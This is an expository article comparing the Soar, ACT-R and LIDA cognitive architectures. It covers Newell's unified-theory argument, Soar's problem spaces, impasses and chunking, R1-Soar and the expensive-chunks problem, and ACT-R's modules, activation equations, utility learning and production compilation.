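# Soar, ACT-R and LIDA: three cognitive architectures, their claims and the agents built with them

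## What a cognitive architecture is, and what the three projects set out to do

Soar, ACT-R and LIDA are cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a computer program, based on a theory, that specifies the parts of a mind that stay the same whatever the mind is doing. Work on Soar began in the early 1980s. ACT-R developed from a theory that the psychologist John Anderson published in the 1970s, and LIDA from a software agent that Stan Franklin's group built for the US Navy around 2000. Their designers draw on psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, and have used the architectures to explain how people think and to build agents that do useful work.

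The term "architecture" comes from computer engineering. A computer's processor, its memory and the links between them stay fixed while programs and data change, so the same machine can keep an inventory or play chess. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), who designed Soar, applied this division to people in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*. They describe the architecture of the mind as the fixed system of mechanisms underlying cognitive behaviour. What a person does also depends on their goal, the situation and the knowledge they bring to it.

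Newell and colleagues argue that if the architecture worked perfectly, an observer could predict behaviour from goals and knowledge alone and would never notice the architecture. It becomes visible through its limitations, such as slow responses, memory errors and slips of the tongue. Regularities that hold across very different tasks are another clue. For example, the time people need for a task falls with practice along a power law, roughly T = aN^(−b), where N is the number of repetitions and a and b are constants for the task. The curve has much the same shape for almost any task, so its cause probably lies in the architecture and not in any one skill.

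*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives an example in which people imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when they last saw the sister of the person it now names. Most people can do this easily. They read the inverted word as "MOM", know that a mother's sister is an aunt, and remember seeing her. They have no special mechanism for this question, and instead use fixed machinery for holding an image in mind, looking up a fact, recalling an event and choosing what to do next. Their knowledge includes the facts that this particular aunt exists and that she came to lunch in March. A different question would require different knowledge but use the same machinery, which is why Laird describes an architecture as "task-independent infrastructure".

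### Memories and production rules

The aunt question also involves the main kinds of memory. Working memory holds what the agent currently represents about its situation and goals, which here includes the image of the word and the instruction it has yet to answer. Declarative memory holds long-term knowledge that the agent must retrieve before using it. Psychologists divide it into semantic memory, for facts (who the mother's sister is), and episodic memory, for past experiences (the lunch). Procedural memory holds knowledge of how and when to act, such as how to understand a spoken sentence or when to search memories of past experiences to answer a question.

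Facts, skills and records of past events are different kinds of knowledge, but the designer of an architecture has to decide whether to store them separately. Soar's design has changed on this point. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes a version that kept all three kinds in one long-term memory. The version Laird described three decades later has three long-term memories.

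Soar and ACT-R both represent procedural knowledge as production rules, which are if-then units that act when their conditions match the contents of working memory. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, brought production rules into psychology, and Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) trace how in *In Pursuit of Mind*. Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud over puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. Their earlier program, the General Problem Solver, chose at each step the action that would most reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal. People often chose differently. Many of their choices seemed to come from separate pieces of knowledge, each triggered by some feature of the puzzle at that moment. So Newell and Simon wrote each piece as a condition and an action, and took the name "production"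 from the logician Emil Post.

A toy program of Newell's from 1973, which Laird and Rosenbloom reprint, makes the idea concrete. Its working memory has room for five items and at the start contains AA, an item beginning with EE, and three items that no rule mentions. There are four rules:

1. If AA and BB are present, mark AA as old.
2. If CC and BB are present, print "HI".
3. If DD and an EE item are present, add BB.
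4. If AA is present, add CC and DD.

When several rules match, the one highest on the list acts. At first only rule 4 matches, and it adds CC and DD, pushing out two older items. Rule 3 can then act and adds BB, so all four rules match. Rule 1 acts because it is highest, and marks AA as old, so rule 1 no longer matches. Rule 2 then prints its greeting repeatedly, because nothing removes the items that trigger it.

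The order 4, 3, 1, 2 came from matching the rules against a changing memory; the program didn't specify it. A designer can therefore give such a system new knowledge by adding a rule, without rewriting a master plan, and the system can respond to an unexpected event as soon as it enters working memory. But the behaviour of even four rules is hard to foresee, as the endless greeting shows. Any such system also needs a policy for choosing when several rules match. Newell used list order in this program, and later architectures used other policies.

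### Newell's argument for unified theories

Newell also wanted a fixed architecture for a larger reason, which was that he doubted psychology's experiments would ever add up to a coherent whole. He made this argument in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), a commentary on the papers of a psychology symposium at Carnegie Mellon University, though he praised the experiments themselves. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to the recall of word lists, and 24 either-or questions they used to try to explain them, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and one memory system or two. Researchers hoped to settle these questions one at a time, as in the parlour game, but Newell thought they never got settled. One of his examples was the finding that people who hear different items in each ear report them more easily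 one ear at a time than in simultaneous pairs. Hundreds of papers over some eighteen years had tried to explain it, and a new explanation appeared in *Science* while he was preparing his remarks.

The first part of Newell's diagnosis was that people can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals, their background knowledge and small details of the set-up. An experimenter who averages over methods gets, in his words, "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". To work out which method a subject used, one needs a theory of the mind's fixed machinery, especially its control structure, which determines which mental operation comes next. Most theories of the day left the control structure out. Newell complained that one well-known model of memory described the memory stores precisely but introduced a new control process for every task. The second part was that nobody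 put the results together. Researchers summarised earlier work qualitatively in their papers and dropped the detail, so they could use a single new finding to challenge one piece of a theory without having to fit the rest of the evidence.

Newell offered three remedies, which he thought compatible. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental task. They could take one complex activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could write a single program that performs many laboratory tasks, reading the instructions for each as a human subject does. Cognitive architectures follow most directly from this last proposal. Newell also said that production systems were the only model of human control processes he knew of at the time.

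Newell's book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), which grew out of lectures at Harvard in 1987, turned this complaint into a programme. A unified theory of cognition is a single set of mechanisms meant to account for all of human cognition. Newell's central argument was that every piece of behaviour involves most of the mind. Someone who presses a key when a light comes on has to perceive the light, remember the instruction, decide and move, so a theory of only one of these rests on unstated assumptions about the others. Newell wrote that "it is one mind that minds them all", and *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) took the passage containing this line as the starting point for its account of ACT-R. In the *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), Newell added that psychology already had a great mass of reliable findings to constrain such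 a theory. He applied Soar to typing, memory, logic puzzles, language and child development, and acknowledged that he covered some in more depth than others. He presented Soar as an example of a unified theory and wanted others to compete with it.

The book also organised cognition by time scale. Rosenbloom and colleagues give a version of the scheme in which each level takes about ten times as long as the one below it:

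| Approximate time | What happens | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 milliseconds | Activity of neural circuits | Neural |
| 10 milliseconds | Access to the knowledge that a symbol refers to | Cognitive |
| 100 milliseconds | One elementary deliberate operation or choice | Cognitive |
| 1 second | A short sequence of such operations | Cognitive |
| 10 seconds | Attainment of a simple goal | Cognitive |
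| Longer | Behaviour describable by goals and knowledge | Rational |

The boundaries are approximate. *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (Anderson, 2002) assigns effects of ten milliseconds to Newell's biological band, below cognition proper, and includes a social band above the rational one. The ordering matters more than the exact boundaries because researchers can use it to decide where to look for the architecture. A response that takes half a second leaves little time for learned strategy, so the effects of the fixed machinery can be visible. Over an hour, the person's knowledge and goals obscure those effects. The ordering also makes an architecture a very ambitious project, since a theory of steps lasting a fraction of a second is supposed to support an account of how someone does a day's work.

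Not everyone accepted the case. Simon, Newell's closest collaborator, preferred programs that covered a good range of tasks but were not meant to model the whole mind. Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, argued that Newell had no adequate answer to the difficulties that beset psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. They also raised the problem of irrelevant specification: a program will not run until its author has filled in every detail, including many that the theory leaves open. When the program matches human data, it can be hard to tell whether the match is due to the theory or to those added details. Cooper and Shallice did not think that this ruled unified theories out, but it makes a running program weaker evidence for a theory of mind than it first appears. This applies to ACT-R and LIDA as much as to Soar.

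### The three projects

Newell and two younger colleagues, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began Soar at Carnegie Mellon in 1982. It grew partly out of a teaching tool for an introductory course in artificial intelligence. Laird and Rosenbloom recall that in the summer of 1983 the three decided to commit their research to it as an architecture for general intelligence. Laird later continued the work at the University of Michigan and Rosenbloom at the University of Southern California. The Soar project's website lists three US military funders: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. It describes the aim as supporting "all the capabilities required of a general intelligent agent". Psychology was a source of ideas from the start, but the first versions had to meet purely functional demands, and the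 attempt to model human cognition came later. Rosenbloom and colleagues thought it most useful to study general intelligence without separating human from artificial intelligence. Laird writes that in practice the focus has mainly been on AI agents.

ACT-R (adaptive control of thought–rational) was developed by John Anderson and a large group of collaborators, for most of its history at Carnegie Mellon. Anderson set out the first ACT theory in a 1976 book, *Language, Memory, and Thought*, and the version called ACT-R followed in 1993. NASA and the Office of Naval Research supported the research behind the 2004 account, in which Anderson and colleagues adopt Newell's goal of explaining "how all the components of the mind worked to produce coherent cognition" and offer ACT-R as their best hypothesis. They wanted a theory that could handle real-world tasks and make sense of brain-imaging data.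 ACT-R is primarily a model of people, so an ACT-R program that solved a problem faster than any human could would count as a failure of the theory.

LIDA comes from the Cognitive Computing Research Group at the University of Memphis. The group's founder, Stan Franklin, was a mathematician who worked on topology until the mid-1980s, when he became interested in intelligent systems. The group's first large system, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), assigned sailors to jobs. LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) is its successor. The project's founding date is less firm than Soar's; Graesser, Kugele and Strain, in *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, place both a large Navy grant and the development of LIDA around 2000. LIDA is based on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In *The Mind According to LIDA*, Franklin states the project's question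 as "How do minds work, be they human, animal, or artificial?" This is the broadest of the three projects' goals and the furthest from a finished program, since Franklin describes the model as only "partly computational". Much of it is conceptual theory, and software implements a portion.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

All three groups compare their systems with people, but "human-level behaviour" can mean different things. It may mean that a program matches human data by taking as long as people do, making the same errors and improving with practice at the same rate. It may mean that a program does a job that people do, in which case only the result matters, and the program need not work the way a person would. Or it may mean that one system covers the range of human abilities, so that it can hold a conversation, learn a trade and find its way home.

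Success in one sense is poor evidence of success in another. A pocket calculator does sums that people were once paid to do, but it doesn't show how people did them. A model can reproduce reaction times in a laboratory task to within a few milliseconds and be incapable of anything else. Range is the hardest to establish, because no single demonstration is enough. Newell wanted each candidate theory to play a game of "Anything you can do, I can do", and he drew up lists of what a human architecture must achieve. Anderson and Lebiere (2004) later condensed these lists into twelve criteria in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*.

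The projects lean towards different senses of "human-level". ACT-R's modellers mostly claim that their models match human data. Many Soar agents do particular jobs, although the project's stated ambition is to handle a wide range of tasks. Franklin's group has made claims in all three senses: IDA did a job, LIDA agents reproduce the results of psychological experiments, and the model as a whole is supposed to cover everything mental between a stimulus and a response. It is fair to judge each system by the sense its builders claimed. If they promised only that a simulated pilot could fly a mission, it shouldn't be faulted for lacking human reaction times or credited with general intelligence for flying it.

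## R1-Soar: configuring computers with a general problem solver

In the first half of the 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program called R1 to work out how to assemble its VAX and PDP-11 computers. Each customer ordered a different list of parts. R1 added any missing parts and decided how to place modules (circuit boards) in backplanes, backplanes in boxes and boxes in cabinets, with enough power and the right cabling. R1 was an expert system, a program that does a specialist's job by applying many hand-written rules. *Soar* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) reports that in about 1984 it had 3,300 rules and more than 7,000 component descriptions. R1 searched very little, because at almost every point some rule matched the situation and supplied the next step.

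In *R1-Soar*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1985) rebuilt part of R1 in Soar. One of them, John McDermott, had written R1. A general problem solver can make progress on a task by trial and error even with little knowledge of it, and the group wanted to see whether one could also do a job that depends on expertise. They first gave Soar only the physical steps of the task, such as putting a module in a slot, and the constraints on a finished computer. Then they added expertise a little at a time and counted the decisions Soar needed.

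### Problem spaces, operators and decisions

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which is a set of possible situations (states) and the operators that turn one state into another. In R1-Soar, a state was a partly configured computer, and an operator might place a module or move on to the next box. The larger of the two versions had 34 operators, 26 of which rules could carry out directly. The other eight, such as configuring a whole backplane, were too complex for that and had their own problem spaces with smaller operators.

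Soar separates operators from rules. In Newell's toy program each rule was an action, so the program had to pick one of the matching rules. In Soar, all the matching rules act in parallel. In their 1991 analysis, Rosenbloom and colleagues describe this as memory retrieval: a rule's conditions specify when a piece of knowledge is relevant, and its action puts that knowledge into working memory. Soar then chooses between operators. Separate rules propose, evaluate and apply an operator, so a programmer can add a reason for or against an action without changing the rules that perform it.

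In the current version of Soar, as Laird describes it, each decision cycle has five phases:

1. **Input.** Information from perception and from other memories enters working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** Rules draw conclusions about the situation, propose operators and evaluate them, until no rule has anything to add.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure picks one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules that match the chosen operator carry it out, by changing working memory or writing a command to the motor system.
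5. **Output.** The architecture sends the commands on.

The version behind R1-Soar had no contact with an outside world, so its cycle consisted only of elaboration and a decision.

Rules evaluate operators using a small, fixed vocabulary of preferences. A preference can mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, rank it above or below another, or mark the choice as indifferent. Later versions also allow numeric preferences, for reinforcement learning. Because each rule contributes independently, preferences can conflict. The selection procedure drops rejected operators, then any ranked below another, and chooses at random among the rest if the rules have marked them as indifferent. It has no default choice, so if two operators remain and no rule has compared them, the procedure fails and Soar reaches an impasse.

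The 1987 paper lists four kinds of impasse. In a tie, the preferences don't favor any one candidate over the others. In a conflict, one preference ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. In a rejection impasse, the rules have ruled out every candidate. In a no-change impasse, the cycle has produced nothing new, often because no rule can carry out the selected operator. Laird's current list merges ties with conflicts and has two other types, one where no rule proposes an operator and one where the same operator stays selected.

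Soar responds to any impasse by creating a substate, a new workspace linked to the original state, where it tries to find the missing knowledge. It can do everything in a substate that it can do in the original state, including reach another impasse, so substates can be nested. Programmers never write instructions to set subgoals, and Newell and colleagues considered this automatic creation of goals the most novel feature of the design. Soar also removes a substate as soon as it has no purpose. In Laird's example, a robot is deliberating over which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The proposals to move the other blocks lapse, only one option remains, and the deliberation ends.

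### A tie, a look-ahead and a learned rule

Newell and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame with one gap:

```
 start        goal
 2 8 3        1 2 3
 1 6 4        8 _ 4
 7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

Three tiles can slide into the gap at the start: the 6 from above, the 7 from the left and the 5 from the right. A proposal rule matches once for each tile and creates three acceptable operators. If no rule compares them, the selection procedure finds a tie, and the architecture creates a substate for choosing among the three moves.

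Soar comes with 52 general-purpose rules for such occasions. Here they supply a problem space with three copies of a single operator, "evaluate this candidate". The rules mark the copies as indifferent because otherwise Soar would reach a tie over which candidate to evaluate first, then another over how to settle that tie, and so on without end.

If Soar begins with the 6, no rule can evaluate the move directly, so a second impasse follows and creates a second substate. There, the general-purpose rules look ahead by reconstructing the original position and trying the move on it. A rule written for the puzzle then scores the result +1 if the move has put a tile where the goal requires it, −1 if it has taken a tile out of its proper place, and 0 otherwise. The 6 has reached its proper place and scores +1. The 7 and the 5 were already in theirs, so moving either scores −1. Other rules convert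 these scores into preferences for moving the 6, which breaks the tie. Both substates then disappear, and Soar makes the move in the original problem space.

Chunking now turns this reasoning into new rules. Whenever a substate produces a result, the architecture works backwards through its record of the rules that led there and finds what each of them tested. If a tested fact arose within the substate, the architecture looks for the rule that created it and continues from there. If the fact already existed before the substate, it becomes a condition of the new rule, and the result becomes the action. The look-ahead with the 6 yields a rule that amounts to this:

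> If the move being evaluated would slide a tile into the gap, and the goal has that tile there, the evaluation is +1.

The rule contains no mention of the number 6, because nothing in the substate tested the number, and it ignores the tiles that didn't move. It therefore applies to any tile, anywhere on the board. Resolving the tie itself produces further rules, which create the preferences directly, so the next similar position causes no impasse. (ACT-R has a comparable mechanism, production compilation.)

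On one complete puzzle, Soar examined 20 positions without chunking and 15 with it, so rules learned early in the attempt reduced the search later in the same attempt. When Soar repeated the puzzle, it examined 10. When it had practised only on a puzzle with a different start and goal, it examined 16. Chunking did not improve the scoring rule, which is a crude guide to progress, so the learned rules reproduced the scoring rule's mistakes faster.

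### What R1-Soar achieved

The first version of R1-Soar covered about 16% of what R1 did, and a later one about 25%. This included the most involved part of the job, assigning modules to backplanes. On one small order, the group compared three levels of built-in expertise, each with and without chunking:

| Expert rules added by hand | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Decisions after learning | Rules learned |
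|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

The basic system had 232 rules, and only ten more, holding expert knowledge, were needed to match the guidance in the original R1 for this task. These ten cut the running time from 29 minutes to two and a half. Chunking had a similar effect without a human expert, but it needed more rules because the learned ones were more specific than those written by hand.

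The seven decisions in the fourth column are less impressive than they look because they come from running the same order again. Seven is the number of steps left when no choice has to be worked out. Newell and colleagues note that this style of chunking creates many rules that will apply again only in an identical rerun. DEC's customers did not all order the same computer, so it is more useful to measure how much learning from one order helps with the next.

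In a second experiment, the group ran the larger version, which already had 27 expert rules, on 15 typical orders and let the learned rules accumulate. The first learning pass reduced the number of decisions by 14% on average, mostly through reuse within a single order. Transfer between orders was small and sometimes harmful, when an overly general rule sent the search down a wrong path. Repeating the same 15 orders brought the total saving to 49%, and a second round of learning raised it to 84%, so most of the gain again came from repetition. Transfer was limited partly because many of the hand-written rules tested for exact numbers where a comparison would have done, and chunking carried those tests over into the learned rules.

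R1-Soar ran about 1.5 times slower than R1 after allowing for differences in the underlying software. It remained a research system, although DEC was drawing on its problem structure in a revision of R1. It supports the claim that Soar can do a job that people do, but only for part of that job. On that part, it showed that one system could follow expert rules where it had them and search where it didn't, without a programmer deciding in advance when to switch.

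### "An architecture for general intelligence"

The 1987 paper, subtitled *An Architecture for General Intelligence*, begins with what Soar was meant to do. It was to work on the full range of tasks, from routine to extremely difficult, use the full range of problem-solving methods and representations, and learn about every aspect of its tasks. The paper immediately adds that the existing program achieved this only in part. By then Soar had run more than a dozen standard AI puzzles, a few routine procedures, parts of three larger expert systems and some small demonstrations, including one that parsed sentences. The paper also reports that Soar could not plan deliberately, acquire a new task by itself, invent a new way to represent a problem, learn from instruction or recover from an overly general rule.

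The authors expected so much from one design mainly because many different methods had emerged from it. AI researchers use the term "weak methods" for strategies that require little knowledge of the task, such as trying every option in turn or always taking the step that looks best. Programmers usually wrote each method as a separate procedure, with another procedure to choose between them. In Soar, a programmer could leave these procedures out and supply only facts about the task.

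In the eight puzzle, the programmers gave Soar a way to score positions and a rule that prefers moves with better scores. This produced steepest-ascent hill climbing, the method of comparing all available moves and taking the one that improves the position most, although nobody had programmed that method explicitly. If Soar can recognise the finished puzzle but can't score earlier positions, the same machinery produces a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another. If an opponent makes every second move, it produces minimax, a standard method in chess programs. The paper lists about thirty such methods that versions of Soar had used. Because preferences add up, each new piece of knowledge takes effect without any change to the rest.

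This is a real simplification, but it is narrower than the word "general" suggests. All the standard weak methods search through a space of states, as Newell and colleagues say themselves, and so does Soar. Part of the method also comes from the 52 general-purpose rules, which set up the comparison and the look-ahead. Without them, or equivalent knowledge of the task, Soar can fall into an endless series of impasses. The variety of methods is therefore good evidence that Soar unifies problem solving by search, but it is little evidence about abilities that nobody had yet tried to express as search, such as learning a task from a teacher.

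### Symbols without neurons

This account does not refer to the brain, although chunking came from psychology. Newell and Rosenbloom had used an earlier form of it to explain the power law of practice, and the Soar group turned that explanation into a learning mechanism for machines. They did not ask how neurons might implement it. Laird's reason is the hypothesis that there are "sufficient regularities above the neural level" to capture what the human mind does. Soar therefore represents most knowledge as symbols. These are currently implemented in C and C++, but Soar's designers are not committed to any particular implementation.

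Rosenbloom and colleagues defend the decision to work at the cognitive band of Newell's time scale, the level at which a system retrieves knowledge, makes choices and pursues goals. They argue that models of neurons need this level of organisation to handle complex tasks, and that purely logical models need it to run fast enough. They don't consider work on neurons a mistake, and say that a complete understanding of intelligence would require every level.

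R1-Soar gives this view some support, because a system of symbols and rules did part of a skilled job, but it isn't evidence that people configure computers the same way. The view also depends on the engineering assumption that designers can safely ignore the lower level as long as it works quickly and predictably. Soar's own learning soon made that assumption harder to defend.

### Expensive chunks

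The R1-Soar results are counts of decisions, which reflect running time only if each decision takes about as long as before. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, checked this on eight small tasks. Chunking reduced the number of rule actions in all of them, by factors of 5 to 14. In four tasks, however, Soar spent more total time matching rules against working memory than it had before learning. The worst case was a magic-square problem, where Soar needed less than a sixth of the actions but each took about 25 times as long, so the matching took four times as long overall. In the eight puzzle, another of the four, the extra time per action cancelled out the entire gain.

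The cause is easiest to see in a task where Soar must find a route between two points on a grid. Suppose working memory records only that each point is "connected" to four neighbours. After finding a route four steps long, Soar learns a rule of roughly this form: if the current point connects to a second, the second to a third, the third to a fourth and the fourth to the goal, prefer the move to the second point. This very general rule covers any two points four steps apart. To test it, the matcher follows every possible path of that length, producing 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. The original search needed four partial matches at each step. Soar can use its knowledge to cut short a search through a problem space, but the matcher cannot, so it always looks for every solution. In the worst case, its work grows exponentially with the number of conditions in the rule.

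Tambe and colleagues found only these four cases among several dozen tasks in the project's history, and R1-Soar was not one of them. The problem still mattered because the project aimed to build agents that would run without supervision, and a single learned rule could drastically slow such an agent without warning.

Other researchers dealt with learned rules that were slow to match by estimating whether each was worth keeping and discarding the bad ones. Tambe and colleagues rejected this for Soar. Because Soar cannot inspect its own rules, a fixed mechanism in the architecture would have had to make the estimate, and any such mechanism will sometimes lack the knowledge to make it correctly. They objected to a time limit on matching for the same reason, since it might cut off a rule that was controlling a device at a critical moment. Better matching algorithms and parallel hardware could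 speed up matching but not remove the exponential growth in matching time.

They restricted working memory so that each attribute of an object could have only one value. A grid point, for example, had one neighbour up, one down, one left and one right, instead of four "connected" neighbours. The learned rule then describes a particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and takes four partial matches to test. Such rules are less general, and in the grid example Soar needs 25 of them to cover what one broad rule did. The restriction was still worthwhile in the tests. On the eight puzzle, Soar learned 86 rules instead of 11, but its running time after learning fell from 35 seconds to 9. Programmers also had to write any unordered set, such as the blocks on a table, as a list or some other structure. For R1-Soar, the conversion took about two days.

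Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, objected that the 1990 restriction made tasks harder to encode and learned rules too narrow. They traced the slow matching of learned rules to information that the learning process discarded. For example, the original reasoning had followed the advice of search-control rules, but the learned rule left that advice out, so the matcher explored paths that the reasoning had never taken. Their modified algorithm keeps this information, and they proved that using a rule learned with it takes no more computation than the reasoning it replaces. The rules become somewhat more specific, but less so than under the restriction.

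Even rules that each take little computation to match can slow a system down if there are enough of them. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) studied this with a program called Dispatcher-Soar, which started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112. Doorenbos then examined a system that learned 113,938 rules, and reported in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993) that the standard matching algorithms did not scale well to such numbers. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking for Matching a Large Number of Learned Rules* (1994) addressed this by having the matcher skip work on one part of a rule while another part has nothing to match. According to Kim and Rosenbloom, methods of this kind allowed a system to learn more than a million rules while the computation needed for matching grew more slowly than the number of rules.

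The Soar group has since rewritten chunking. Laird reports that the new version produces rules that are faithful to the original reasoning and as general as that reasoning permits, which addresses the problem R1-Soar had with overly general rules. He also reports that creating the rules takes much less time than they save. Matching still influences the design because it takes significantly more computation as working memory grows. Laird gives this as the reason an agent can't simply keep everything it knows in working memory and needs a separate long-term memory for facts.

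## ACT-R and algebra: predicting behaviour and brain activity

Soar's designers care how long a step takes mainly because an agent has to keep up with its surroundings. In ACT-R, step times are part of the theory, because the models are meant to match human timing. Anderson's group tested this on children learning to solve equations, comparing the model with both their behaviour and their brain activity. Yulin Qin, Anderson and others reported the experiment in 2004, and Anderson published the ACT-R model of it in 2005. *A central circuit of the mind* (Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, 2008) summarises both.

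The children were 11 to 14 years old and worked for an hour a day over six days. On Day 0 they had private tutoring in solving linear equations, and on Days 1 to 5 they practised on a computer. Some equations, such as 1x + 0 = 4, needed no real work. Others needed one step (3x + 0 = 12, or 1x + 8 = 12) or two (7x + 1 = 29). On Days 1 and 5 the children solved equations in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity.

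### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that each handle one kind of information. A model solving 7x + 3 = 38 uses six of them. The visual module reads pieces of the equation from the screen, and the retrieval module looks up arithmetic facts in declarative memory. The imaginal module holds the current form of the equation and changes it, for instance from 7x = 38 − 3 to 7x = 35. The goal module tracks the current step, such as getting rid of the 3. The manual module presses the key for the answer. The procedural module contains the production rules that coordinate the other modules.

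A great deal can happen inside a module at once. The retrieval module, for example, compares a request with many memories in parallel. But it passes on only the result, through a buffer that holds a single ACT-R chunk, such as the fact that 8 − 3 = 5. The production rules respond to the buffers and to nothing else. A rule for this task might read:

> IF the goal is to simplify the left side, and the equation has the form ax + b = c, THEN request c − b from memory.

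In each cycle the procedural module finds the rules that match the buffers, selects one and carries out its action, which changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. ACT-R allows about 50 milliseconds for this.

Laird (2022) points out in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R has no working memory apart from these buffers, whereas Soar's working memory can grow without limit. An ACT-R model therefore has to leave many intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them as needed. This suits a theory of human short-term memory but is awkward for building practical agents, and ACT-R programmers often add extra buffers for particular tasks. Soar's parallel rules matter less than one might expect, because Soar still selects one operator at a time, and in models of people that choice also takes roughly 50 milliseconds.

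ACT-R allows only one rule to act at a time, so it predicts that two well-practised tasks using different senses and different responses will interfere only when both need a rule at the same moment. Anderson and colleagues (2004) apply this to an experiment in which people pressed a key to show where something appeared on a screen and spoke to classify a tone. The tasks took 279 and 445 milliseconds when done separately, and 283 and 456 when done together. The ACT-R model also shows almost no interference, because it takes longer to detect a tone than a position, so the tasks need a rule at different times. When both need a rule at once, the delay should be at most 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry found some interference even after long practice and thought the maximum delay was more likely 20 to 40 milliseconds, but they argued against any central bottleneck. Their result fits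 ACT-R but does not favour it over theories in which several responses can be selected at once.

### How activation sets retrieval time

Every ACT-R chunk has an activation, which determines how likely the model is to retrieve it and how long that takes. The total activation of chunk *i* is

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

The first term, B_i, is the base-level activation, which reflects how useful the chunk has been in the past. The second reflects the context. Each item *j* in the current goal has an attention weight W_j, normally an equal share of 1, and an association of strength S_ji with the chunk. The base level follows from the chunk's history:

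B_i = ln(Σ_k t_k^(−d))

Here t_k is the time since the *k*th use, and *d* is a rate of decay that modellers usually set at 0.5. Retrieval time is then

T_i = F·e^(−A_i)

where F is a constant that scales the result to seconds.

Suppose a child used the fact 8 − 3 = 5 one second, ten seconds and a hundred seconds ago. Take d = 0.5 and F = 1 second, and ignore context, noise and the possibility of failure. The three uses contribute 1, 0.32 and 0.1, which add up to 1.42. The activation is the natural logarithm of that sum, about 0.35, so retrieval takes about 0.71 seconds. Without the most recent use, the activation is about −0.88 and retrieval takes 2.4 seconds. The benefit of a recent use fades quickly. If the child used the fact all three times but then doesn't use it for another minute, retrieval slows to about 3.1 seconds.

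Practice has a more lasting effect. If someone uses a fact *n* times at a steady rate, its base level rises by about half the logarithm of *n*, so retrieval time falls in proportion to 1/√n. ACT-R derives the power law of practice from how memories decay and accumulate, whereas the early theory of chunking derived it from learned rules.

The context term explains why people are slower to recognise a fact about something when they know many facts about it. In an experiment by Peter Pirolli and Anderson, participants practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. ACT-R sets the strength of association at S − ln(fan), where the fan is the number of facts linked to the word and S is a constant. If attention is divided equally among "hippie", "in" and "park", going from one fact to three about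 both the person and the place lowers activation by about 0.73, which roughly doubles retrieval time. The predicted times correlated at 0.986 with the observed ones. The researchers estimated two constants, but these only scale and shift the predictions, so they cannot change the correlation.

Activation also varies randomly from moment to moment, and retrieval fails if it is below a threshold τ. The probability of success is

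P_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A_i − τ)/s))

where *s* sets the amount of noise and is typically about 0.4. The model retrieves a chunk at the threshold half the time, and one 0.5 above it about 78% of the time. Production rules cannot read any of these numbers. As Laird notes, an agent can learn about them only indirectly, for example by noticing that a retrieval was slow.

### Choosing rules and making new ones

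When several rules match, ACT-R selects the one with the highest utility, after adding some noise. In the 2004 version the utility of a rule was

U = PG − C

where P is the estimated probability that using the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost, usually in time. The model estimates P from the proportion of past successes, and starts from a prior estimate so that one lucky trial does not settle the matter.

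The noise makes ACT-R sometimes choose the worse option, as people do. In one experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one of them lit up on 90% of trials. Picking that button every time would give the most correct guesses, but in many such situations people choose each option about as often as it turns out to be right. With one value fitted to the data, the ratio of G to the noise, ACT-R's model would settle at choosing the better button on 86% of trials.

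Later versions of ACT-R update utility with a simpler rule from reinforcement learning:

U_new = U_old + α(R − U_old)

R is the reward that follows the rule's use, minus the time between the two, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2 and R is 10, a rule's utility rises from 5 to 6. Both versions make ACT-R more likely to choose a rule that has worked before.

New rules come from production compilation, which merges two rules that acted one after the other. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with someone who has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". One rule starts a memory retrieval for the answer to the word on the screen, and a second types the result. Compilation builds the retrieved fact into a single rule that types 7 when the word is "vanilla", which saves the time the retrieval took. Two rules cannot merge when the second has to wait for input from outside the model. If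 one rule directed the eyes to read a word and the next acted on that word, merging them would leave the model "hallucinating the identity of the word".

A compiled rule takes over gradually. Its estimated chance of success starts at zero and moves 5% of the remaining way towards its parent's each time the model recreates it, so it needs about fourteen repetitions to get halfway. Soar's chunking, by contrast, produces a usable rule from a single episode. The gradual start helps ACT-R reproduce people's slow improvement.

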